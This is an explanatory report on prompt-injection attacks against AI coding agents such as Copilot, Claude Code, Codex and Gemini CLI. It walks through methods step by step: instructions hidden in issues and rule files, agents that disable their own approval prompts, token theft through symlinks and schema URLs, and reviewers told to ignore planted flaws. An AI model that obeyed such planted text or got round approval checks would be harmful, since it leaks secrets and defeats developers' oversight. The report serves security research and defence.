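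None of the changes reduced what the assistant could read by default, even though in every case the injected text came from one project and the stolen data from another. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, extended to GitLab and Azure DevOps projects, would have stopped all four leaks as the researchers carried them out. It would also prevent useful work, such as asking how a change in one repository affects another. Legit Security says that Copilot needs access to private repositories to answer accurately. The rule would not protect a confidential issue in the same project as the attacker's text.

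The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that image attacks haven't happened than that MCP attacks haven't, because an image request leaves little for the victim to notice, especially if the image is invisible. An MCP agent leaves a pull request or comment on the platform and a record of its tool calls. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the Azure DevOps technique outside Manifold's tests, and suggests that teams search those records for jobs, wiki reads and comments that a code review wouldn't need.

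## How does injected text lead to code running in a developer's workspace?

A chat assistant that follows instructions in injected text can leak what it reads. An agent in the editor can also change files and run commands, so the same text can make it run an attacker's program on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Security researchers call this remote code execution.

The agent may run the attacker's command directly, or run a script that came with the project. It may also write to a file that another program reads and acts on, such as the editor's settings. The main barrier is the client's approval prompt, so an attacker who has misled the model still has to find an action that needs no approval, or one that the developer will approve without seeing what it really does.

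### Actions that VS Code did not ask about

In 2025 GitHub tested whether planted text could make Copilot's agent mode take harmful actions in VS Code without the user's confirmation. Michael Stepankin, whom the news site The Stack names as the researcher, put instructions in GitHub issues and asked Copilot about those issues. He found flaws in how VS Code handled web addresses, its built-in browser and file edits.

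VS Code let Copilot fetch pages from trusted sites without asking. It judged whether a site was trusted by matching the address against a text pattern instead of working out which server it led to, so an attacker's address could pass if it had a trusted name in the wrong place. In Stepankin's test, GPT-4o read the developer's GitHub access token from a local file and sent it to an outside server.

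The built-in browser leaked the same token more simply. It was meant to preview websites under development on the developer's own machine, but it also opened outside sites without asking. VS Code now asks before either tool opens a new address.

The flaw in file edits led to code execution. The agent saves each edit to disk before VS Code shows the buttons to keep or undo it. VS Code also reloads some settings files as soon as they change, and those files can include the command that starts an MCP server. Stepankin's issue made Copilot replace such a command with one that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. The calculator appeared before he could review the edit.

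VS Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the open project. When GitHub published the assessment, a test version of the editor also required confirmation for edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

Stepankin often had to adjust his wording before a model followed the injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model he tried, but he could still get it to follow them reliably. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the flaws were in the editor, so a more resistant model would have made them harder to exploit without fixing them.

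### An agent that could approve its own commands

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts. Copilot could change files in the open project without asking, including the project's VS Code settings file. An experimental setting in that file, available in the ordinary version of the editor on Windows, macOS and Linux, turned off every confirmation.

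In one demonstration, Rehberger planted instructions in a source file for Copilot to add the setting that lets it run terminal commands without approval. Copilot added it and then opened the calculator. In another demonstration, it downloaded malware that put the machine under remote control. He also hid the instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but less reliably.

He reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it. Microsoft rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation, according to the copy of its assessment in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025).

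Protecting that one setting would not have been enough. Rehberger lists other files in a project folder that can lead to code execution, including task definitions and lists of MCP servers. Settings can also specify the proxy that carries the assistant's traffic. If a developer uses several agents, one might loosen another's restrictions by editing its configuration. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a similar flaw that Rehberger had found in the coding agent Amp.

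Rehberger would prefer that a person approve each edit before the agent changes a file. GitHub says the agent saves edits immediately by design, because it works through many files step by step. Asking for approval only when the agent edits sensitive files is less disruptive, but this protects developers only if every file that could cause code to run is recognised. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed another code-execution flaw in the Copilot Chat extension, rated 8.8, according to STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025).

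### RoguePilot: an issue that becomes the prompt

All of these attacks required the developer to ask Copilot something, but Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that opening a workspace could be enough. When a developer started a codespace, GitHub's cloud workspace, from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt, so the stranger's text replaced the developer's own request.

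Orca called its attack RoguePilot. It worked like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request containing a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file. This one points to a file outside the project folder, where the codespace stores its access token.
2. The attacker opens an issue that refers to the pull request and hides instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment.
3. A developer opens a codespace from the issue. Copilot follows the instructions and brings the pull request's files into the workspace.
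4. Copilot reads the link and so obtains the token. Its safeguards should confine it to the project folder, but they do not follow links to see where they lead.
5. Copilot creates a data file that gives a web address for its schema, a description of the format the data should have. VS Code tries to download the schema automatically, and the address carries the token to the attacker.

The last step works like the image leaks in chat assistants. The token usually grants read and write access, so the attacker could take over the repository and plant code that other people would run.

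GitHub recommends codespaces for keeping a misled agent away from the developer's own computer. RoguePilot does not contradict that advice, but a codespace needs a token to do useful work, and the agent inside it could reach that token.

Orca advises vendors not to pass issue text to an agent automatically, not to follow links out of the workspace, and to restrict schema downloads. Any one of these would have stopped the attack. The makers of Cursor, an editor based on VS Code, had already disabled automatic schema downloads by default after an earlier report. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had patched RoguePilot.

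### Checking one file and writing another

Separate research, *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026), also started from codespaces opened from issues. It describes an earlier attack of this kind and reports that, in response, VS Code began requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, such as changing the editor's settings. Copilot still received the issue text automatically. ahacker1 then asked the security company Hacktron to look for a way around the new confirmations.

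Hacktron found a flaw in a tool that applies a patch, a list of changes to one or more files. Before applying a patch, the tool checked which files it would edit or add, and asked for approval if any were sensitive. A patch can also rename a file as it edits it, but the tool checked only the old name and then wrote the changes to the new one. Copilot could therefore appear to edit a harmless file while overwriting a sensitive one.

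In the demonstration, Copilot overwrote a configuration file for Git, the program that tracks a project's versions. The new configuration made Git run the attacker's command during a routine update, and the command sent out the codespace's access token. A second change, which turned on automatic updates, might have needed the user's approval, but it looked harmless.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks that one action is safe, then performs a different one. Often this happens because an attacker changes something between the check and the action. In Hacktron's case, two parts of the same tool read the same patch differently, so nothing had to change after the check. The reliable fix is to work out the final destination once, check it, and write only there.

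The attack needed a model with access to the patch tool, such as GPT-4.1. Claude models didn't have access, and GitHub might choose one for paying subscribers, so the most likely victims were users without a Copilot subscription. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21523 (GCVE-0-2026-21523)* (2026), Microsoft published a record in February 2026 of a check-and-use flaw in Copilot and VS Code that affected VS Code versions before 1.109.2. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Hacktron found.

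A person, like a program, can approve one action and have a different one carried out. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported that the security company Wiz tested six coding assistants with malicious repositories containing symbolic links. Claude Code's reasoning identified a link's target as its own settings file, but the assistant then asked the user to approve an edit to an ordinary-sounding project file. Cursor and Google's Antigravity also showed the link's name instead of the file it led to. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the accept and reject buttons appeared, so in Wiz's test the attacker's login key was already in place when the user was asked to decide.

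Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem in their assistants. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. However, current versions of Claude Code work out where a link leads. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw in a real attack.

### Rule files and setup instructions from strangers

Attackers don't need such a flaw if the developer has turned approvals off. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents with approvals off would run commands planted in a rule file. Developers often copy these files from public collections without reading every line. The researchers wrote 314 attacks based on a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, including stealing passwords and creating new user accounts. They put each attack in a rule file and asked the agent to tidy up the project according to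 the file's rules.

They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102, choosing models that were current in May 2025. On a TypeScript project, the results were:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
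| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor but better in Copilot, so a model's resistance in one editor doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another.

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't achieve it. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. The rates measure how often the agents complied, but a developer who still reads approval prompts would have had a chance to stop many of the commands.

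The attacker's wording mattered much more than the developer's, which fits the findings of Ye and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, 15 to 19 succeeded whichever of five requests the developer made. When the researchers removed the wording that presented the command as a required part of the job, at most one succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that could avoid the approval prompt for terminal commands. They told the agent to write the harmful commands into the project's main program, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). A developer who later ran the program as usual would run the commands too, though a careful review of the changes could still catch them.

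These rates are out of date because both the editors and the models have changed, but newer models have not removed the problem. In July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, which demonstrates an attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The user asked the agent to review an open-source project for security problems, and files in the project caused it to run a harmful program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the agents were in modes that automatically approve commands they judge safe, so the planted text had to mislead only the software. The brief gives no success rate to compare with the figures from 2025.

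An attacker can keep the harmful command outside the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding AI security flaws. They built a project with ordinary setup instructions and asked Claude Code to get it running. The software failed to start and displayed an error message that gave the command to fix it. Claude Code ran that command, which started a script. The script looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's address book, and ran the record's contents as a command. This gave the attacker control of a command line on the developer's machine.

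The developer saw only two routine messages about the setup. The attacker could change the harmful command at any time by editing the record, without touching the repository.

The repository contained a line that downloads text and runs it, and a scanner or a careful reviewer could flag that pattern without knowing what the text says. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack therefore seems too strong. A person who followed the same instructions by hand would also have been compromised, but Claude Code made the attack easier because it handled the error by itself, so the developer never had to look at the script.

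The planted instructions were part of the task, as they are when an agent implements a stranger's feature request, so a model that separated instructions from data might still have followed them. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script downloads. The agent would then have to run the copy it had shown, because the attacker could send something different if the agent downloaded it again.

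### A plugin flaw in four agents

Developers also fetch plugins, which add functions to an agent and run with its permissions. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to one exact version so that it doesn't change after review. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a way around pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four agents request the pinned version but never verify that they received it.

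An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can supply different code while the plugin still appears pinned to the same version. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, this is possible because of how Git handles a branch (a named line of development) whose name looks like a version's identifier. Gemini CLI has a related flaw in how it fetches the pinned version.

Plugin4Shell is another gap between check and use, but it doesn't involve prompt injection, so training the model to resist planted instructions would not help. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version, the attacker's code can reach the plugin's existing users without their doing anything.

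The attacker first needs control of a plugin that people use. AIR says this is realistic, since it found 925 "skills", a similar kind of add-on, whose repositories had been taken over. AIR has a commercial interest in the threat, since it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. However, two vendors released fixes, which supports its central claim.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI instead of patching it and advises users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 18 September. In the meantime, a marketplace can protect Copilot users by accepting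 only plugins hosted on GitHub, which forbids the misleading branch names that Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow.

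## What happens when agents work on issues and pull requests unattended?

An attacker who wants to run code in a developer's workspace has to wait until the developer opens a project or asks the agent for something. But an outsider can often start a workflow agent by opening an issue or a pull request, and nobody is there to approve or refuse what the agent does next.

These agents also run alongside valuable credentials. GitHub Actions gives each job an access token for the repository, and maintainers can add other secrets, such as a password for publishing releases. The agent also needs a key to call its model, and the key's owner pays for every call. Anyone can read the agent's comments and commits in a public project, so an attacker who gets the agent to include a secret in one can copy it.

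As the security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, when a pull request comes from a fork (a copy of the repository under someone else's account), GitHub Actions normally runs its workflows without the project's secrets and with a read-only token. Workflows from the project's own branches can use the secrets and may get a token with write access. Maintainers can also choose a trigger that gives workflows access to secrets when a stranger opens a pull request.

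The rule keeps strangers' code away from the secrets. It works less well against strangers' text, because an agent in a privileged job can read an instruction and carry it out with its own tools. A sample workflow for Cline, an open-source coding agent, is a simple example. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested it along with workflows for three other agents:

| Part of the workflow | In the Cline sample |
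|---|---|
| Trigger | A comment on an issue that mentions Cline |
| Who can cause it | Anyone who can comment, because the workflow doesn't check the author's role |
| Text inserted | The body of the issue |
| Credentials present | A GitHub token, which the job leaves in its working copy of the project, and a key for the model service |
| Tools | Any command |
| Output channel | A reply that everyone who can read the issue can see |

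The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request and asked for a list of the owner's private repositories. Cline, using the small and rather old model GPT-4o mini, posted the list in all five runs. The same attack failed against agents using Claude and Gemini. The Claude workflow also let the agent run any command, so the attack probably failed there because of the model rather than tighter permissions. A broadly similar attack preceded an unauthorised release of Cline's own software package in February 2026.

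### Copilot proposes a backdoor

A maintainer who assigns an issue to an agent reads the issue first and reviews the pull request at the end, but the agent works alone in between. In *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on Copilot cloud agent, then called Copilot coding agent, that got past both checks.

The researchers built a small web application and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French versions of it. GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, so the researchers hid their instructions in the markup for an image, and a maintainer saw only a friendly feature request.

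The hidden text imitated a conversation in which a person gave Copilot extra instructions and Copilot agreed to follow them. The researchers had learned how to format this conversation by opening another issue that asked Copilot to write out its own context. In that context, the issue's title and description appeared between labelled tags, and Copilot could not tell GitHub's tags from an attacker's. Forging Copilot's agreement made it less likely to refuse, and Ye and colleagues found a similar effect when they forged a model's private reasoning.

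The instructions told Copilot to install a translation package, run a supposed security script, and never mention the script. Copilot's firewall allowed the download because its default list of permitted sites included GitHub's file hosting, where an attacker can store files.

The script altered the project's lock file, which records the exact version and download address of every package the project uses. One address now led to a doctored copy of a genuine package. If the maintainer accepted the pull request and put the application online, the attacker could run commands on its server.

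Someone reading the issue on GitHub's website would not have seen the attack without opening the raw source. The pull request's list of changes did show the changed address, so a reviewer who checked every address in the lock file could have caught it, but Trail of Bits says programmers rarely do that. The researchers had also chosen a feature that needed a new package, so the reviewer would expect the lock file to change.

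A maintainer might have learned more from the agent's log than from its pull request. The attacker could tell Copilot to describe the command as an ordinary installation, but a log that recorded the command would still show the download. Trail of Bits attacked only its own application and did not report a success rate.

### An issue that changed after the maintainer read it

Khan's attack did not depend on a careless reviewer. He reported it to GitHub on 21 May 2025, two days after Copilot's agent entered public preview. It worked in these steps:

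1. The attacker opens a reasonable feature request. The maintainer reads it and assigns it to Copilot.
2. The attacker immediately edits the issue to add instructions, before Copilot has read it.
3. Copilot reads the edited issue and adds a new workflow to its branch, along with the requested feature.
4. The attacker restores the original text and deletes the edit from the issue's history.
5. The attacker opens a pull request against Copilot's branch, which starts the new workflow. The workflow passes the project's secrets to code that the attacker controls.

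The attacker could edit and restore the issue within seconds, and Copilot received a different text from the one the maintainer had approved. This gap between check and use is like the one Hacktron found in Copilot's patch tool, except that here a person did the checking.

GitHub foresaw that Copilot might write a dangerous workflow, so it required a maintainer's approval before any workflow that Copilot triggered could run. But the rule did not cover workflows that Copilot wrote and someone else triggered. Because Copilot's branch belonged to the project, the new workflow had access to the project's secrets and to a token that could change the repository.

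Khan distinguishes instructions that most people would not notice from instructions that nobody could have noticed. The hidden text in Trail of Bits' issue belongs to the first group, since a suspicious maintainer could have found it in the raw source. Khan's attack belongs to the second, because the instructions did not exist yet when the maintainer read the issue, even in the data GitHub provides to other software. Careful review of the finished pull request would not have helped either, because the attacker could start the workflow before anyone accepted Copilot's changes.

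Within two days, GitHub stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting such workflows, and in July it fixed the problem with edited issues. In December it made the privileged trigger use only workflows from a project's default branch, which normally contains code the maintainers have accepted. François Proulx of Boost Security found the same flaw a few days after Khan, which suggests a motivated attacker could have found it too.

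Khan says these fixes ended the risk from this attack. A second vulnerability that he reported in May 2025 still worked when he tested it on 2 December, and he has not published the details. He warns that Copilot will still write a harmful workflow if someone asks it to, so a maintainer has to recognise the danger before approving a run. Khan expects some developers to get tired of approving runs and automate the step. The maintainer's review of the original issue would then be the main human safeguard.

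### Comment and Control: secrets in the agent's reply

Some agents review pull requests or answer issues without waiting for a maintainer to assign them. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents that he calls "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University's help and confirmed that it works against Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

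The name is a play on "command and control", the channel through which hackers direct malware and collect what it steals. Here the channel is GitHub. Techzine explains that the attacker writes a title or a comment, and the agent returns stolen credentials in a comment or a commit. The attacker doesn't need a server, and network restrictions help less because the agent has to communicate with GitHub to do its job.

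Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, copied each pull request's title straight into its prompt, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster. It also started Claude without specifying which tools it could use, in a process that inherited settings from the surrounding job. An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title and get credentials back in the agent's reply.

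The attack on Gemini CLI Action also used visible text. Copilot was harder to attack. Isbarov and colleagues list hidden HTML comments among the places where Guan put instructions. GitHub had added three further protections around Copilot (filtering the job's environment, scanning for secrets and a network firewall). In an article that ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan told a reporter that he had bypassed all three.

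In each case the stolen credentials were the project's own API keys and access tokens, some of which maintainers had supplied so that the agent could work. A maintainer who later saw a strange title or reply could delete it, but would also have to replace the credentials, since the attacker might already have copied them.

### Eleven attacks on live pipelines

Guan's demonstrations don't show how much an attack's success depends on the model and how much on the workflow around it. Isbarov and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their software, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository with a real workflow and opens a malicious issue or pull request. When the agent has finished, GitInject checks what happened, for example whether a token appeared in a comment, and then deletes the repository.

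Earlier tests of agents often simulated the tools instead. The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task through GitInject's real workflows and through three simulators. The attack succeeded in the real workflows for 14 combinations. AgentDojo, the best simulator, missed 10 of these and predicted 8 successes that did not happen. The other two simulators missed all 14.

The simulators missed real attacks because they lacked details that matter to an attacker. For example, GitHub's standard tool for copying a project's files to the machine running a workflow can leave an access token in a settings file. A simulated agent that obeyed an instruction to read that file would find no token there. The researchers point out that these simulators were not designed to reproduce GitHub's job environment.

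Testing in real workflows also showed that one attack was less serious than it first appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions in a failing test's error message, so that an agent repairing the test would attach an existing release's label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. The agent never started when the attempt came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub did not supply information that the workflow needed. The researchers dropped the attack because only someone with write access to the repository could have used it.

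The main experiment covered five workflows, two for Claude Code and one each for OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. These were largely the vendors' own examples. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude Code's action, 2,200 that mentioned Codex's and 1,600 Gemini's. Some of those projects may restrict who can start the agent, so the figures measure how widely developers use these tools, not how many projects are vulnerable.

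Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks, each against the workflows it suited, and ran every combination five times with each model they tested on it. This table counts a combination as a success if the attack worked with at least one model:

| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make the reviewer overlook a planted flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List private repositories | 3 | 1 |
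| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

All four agents failed against at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. Most of the successful thefts and manipulated reviews came from instructions that the attacker had put in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, rather than in an issue or pull request description.

### Text that models resist and files that they obey

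These configuration files are the rule files described earlier. When an outsider opens a pull request, the review workflow copies that version of the project to its machine, including any rule files the outsider has added or changed. The agent's client loads those files before the review begins, so the outsider can write the rules for the agent that reviews the pull request.

The difference between the two routes was large, as these counts of successful attacks show. They leave out the attacks on the owner's bill and the Cline workflow:

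| Model | Issue or pull request description | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

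Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description, and the researchers conclude that frontier models increasingly resist direct instructions there. But seven of the nine obeyed instructions with the same aims in configuration files, so a model's resistance to attacks in descriptions is weak evidence that it will resist them in configuration files.

Gemini CLI hides its own API key from the commands it runs, but a command can still recover the key from the program that started the command. In the clearest comparison, an instruction to do this failed in every run with all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md. The workflow allowed the agent only five simple commands for displaying and searching text, which were enough to find the key.

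An attacker can also use a configuration file to spoil a review without stealing anything. In one test, a pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests, but the code compared secret values in a way that could reveal them through tiny timing differences. The same pull request included a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer not to comment on such comparisons because a separate security team handled them.

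Claude's review described the comparisons as appropriate and criticised only unrelated details. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each review had missed the flaw, then checked the verdicts themselves. A maintainer could have noticed that a contribution about website security also changed the reviewer's instructions, but the sentence looks like an ordinary division of work. The agent ran no suspicious command and posted no secret, so its log would contain little to alarm anyone.

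Rewording made no difference in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each route, the researchers had another model write ten versions of each of two attacks. All the versions in a configuration file worked, and all those in a description failed. But the researchers ran each version only once and did not refine the ones that failed. Ye and colleagues' results with differently framed commands suggest that a persistent attacker might do better.

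Five runs are also too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. Even a low rate might be enough for an attacker who can try again by opening another pull request for free.

It is less clear how many projects a stranger could attack through a configuration file. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow to the trigger that makes secrets available to pull requests from forks, so the Gemini results apply to projects that have done the same. Google documents this option with a security warning. GitHub normally withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, so the Claude and Codex reviewers should not have received their model keys on a stranger's pull request, and the paper does not explain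 how the tests supplied them. This restriction would not apply to a contributor who can create branches in the repository.

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each workflow run from an outside contributor. The researchers left this requirement out of their experiment because it makes the review only partly automatic. Refusing approval stops every attack they tested, but once a run is approved, the requirement doesn't restrict what the agent does. A maintainer would need to look for changed rule files before approving the run.

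The two Claude attacks through CLAUDE.md also worked five times out of five on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the researchers moved the instructions to the description, both attacks failed on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft still succeeded every time, and the manipulated review succeeded once. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as a rule file, but did not confirm this. They wrote their own GitLab workflow around Claude Code, so the GitLab results do not apply to GitLab Duo.

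Newer models might be better at resisting instructions in configuration files. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them, unlike older models from the same companies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both files. The researchers informed the affected companies before publishing, so some of the results may already be out of date. A complete fix is difficult because a rule file is useful only if the agent follows it, and the client doesn't show the model when a file comes from an outsider.

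### A pull request that runs up the bill

The attack that increases the owner's bill worked in all four combinations, including those with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The attacker fills the description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. The request only makes the agent do more of its normal work, so the model has less reason to refuse it than a request to reveal a password.

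One such pull request cost the owner $1.11 in model fees when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused. Refusing still costs money because the model has to read the text first, and the client resends the whole conversation at each step. The researchers estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 if GitHub did not slow the attacker down. A company would hardly notice that amount, but a volunteer project might. The attack would be easy to see, though, because it would flood the repository with huge pull requests.

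### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

A workflow agent can do more damage if it can read other repositories. *GitLost*, by Sasi Levi of Noma Security, describes a July 2026 case that the company found in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The agent worked in an organisation's public repository but could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that Noma's issue resembled a message from a sales executive following up on a customer meeting. In it, Noma asked for the contents of a private repository. Copilot read the repository's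 README and posted it publicly. Noma published the issue and the record of the workflow run.

This agent resembles the triage agent described at the beginning, but it also has access to private data. Restricting the agent to approved outputs did not prevent the leak, because comments were among those outputs and can hold almost any text. A label from a fixed list could hardly have carried the contents of a README.

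Levi's term "unauthenticated" is slightly misleading, because the attacker needs a GitHub account to open an issue, though no access to the organisation. Outsiders normally cannot assign issues, so a maintainer or another automated job must assign the issue before this workflow starts. A maintainer assigning it could notice that a stranger was asking about a private project.

Press reports differ on who was at fault for the leak. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not documented the problem. Expert Insights called the agent misconfigured, and noted that GitHub had designed Agentic Workflows with prompt injection in mind and published security guidance. The default GitHub Actions token can access only the workflow's own repository, so someone had to give this agent wider access, as maintainers may do when an agent works across several projects.

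GitHub can also filter out untrusted content before the agent sees it, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. For an agent that has to answer strangers, this has the same drawback as lockdown mode.

More maintainers now have to decide how much such an agent may read, because GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available for every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). By early September, no one had reported a confirmed use of GitLost outside Noma's demonstration, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026).

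## How common are real attacks, and do they work?

Security researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly against their own projects and accounts. Their tests show what is possible, but not how often anyone tries it. In a census published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware looked for real attempts. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, for hidden text aimed at AI agents.

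They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one in every 3.3 million items, and four more in READMEs.

### How the census found hidden instructions

Searching GitHub for typical attack phrases works badly because so many programmers there discuss prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts for 3,721 phrases and ended up with 123 candidates, of which 116 were false positives. Many of the false positives were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", or vulnerability reports that quoted an attack. The researchers therefore switched to searching for hidden text, whatever its wording.

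Two thirds of the items came from a collection of every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. It let the researchers go back to August 2025 and include comments, but it has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the complete collection.

Software, two language models and human reviewers then narrowed the items down:

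| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Everything scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contains hidden text, apart from routine markers left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small, fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 2,281 |

The reviewers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. This covered an outsider telling a project's agent to skip a security check, but not a maintainer telling the same agent to skip an issue, which is configuration. The reviewers excluded owners testing their own agents and clearly labelled tests that could do no harm. They included posts that claimed to be tests but asked an agent to run commands, since a real attacker could make the same claim.

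### What people hide for agents to read

Attacks made up only 2% of the confirmed findings in issues, pull requests and comments:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct or coordinate the project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steer what an agent writes ("content override") | 374 | 80 |
| Restrict or expose other people's agents ("defensive") | 345 | 23 |
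| Attack | 43 | 4 |

Content overrides are often simple preferences. In 43 cases someone asked an AI reviewer, nearly always Copilot, to write in Japanese. Some are less innocent. One project demanded that every agent add the project's promotional header to files, even in other projects. Defensive text usually tells a contributor's agent to leave part of a form for a human, but it occasionally sets a trap. One project asked automated agents to put robot emojis in the pull request's title, which would reveal that an agent had submitted it.

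The four attacks in READMEs were two distinct attacks and a renamed copy of each. One told visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told them to carry out a long download and training process without asking the user. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories, in case attackers preferred obscure projects, and found no attacks.

Hidden text for agents in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 findings per million in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Attacks did not increase over the same period. The monthly counts from June to September were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and a single account posted 11 of June's 15 on one day.

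### Whom the attackers chose

The 43 attacks in issues and pull requests had three kinds of goal:

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A fake update to the instructions of the agent that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Bait issues that required any agent working on them to star and follow the author's projects |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A fake note telling a Microsoft project's triage agent that an issue had already passed review |

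More than half of the attempts (24) addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that triaged issues. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which Nakibly and Babo take as evidence that the attacker had read the project's workflow first.

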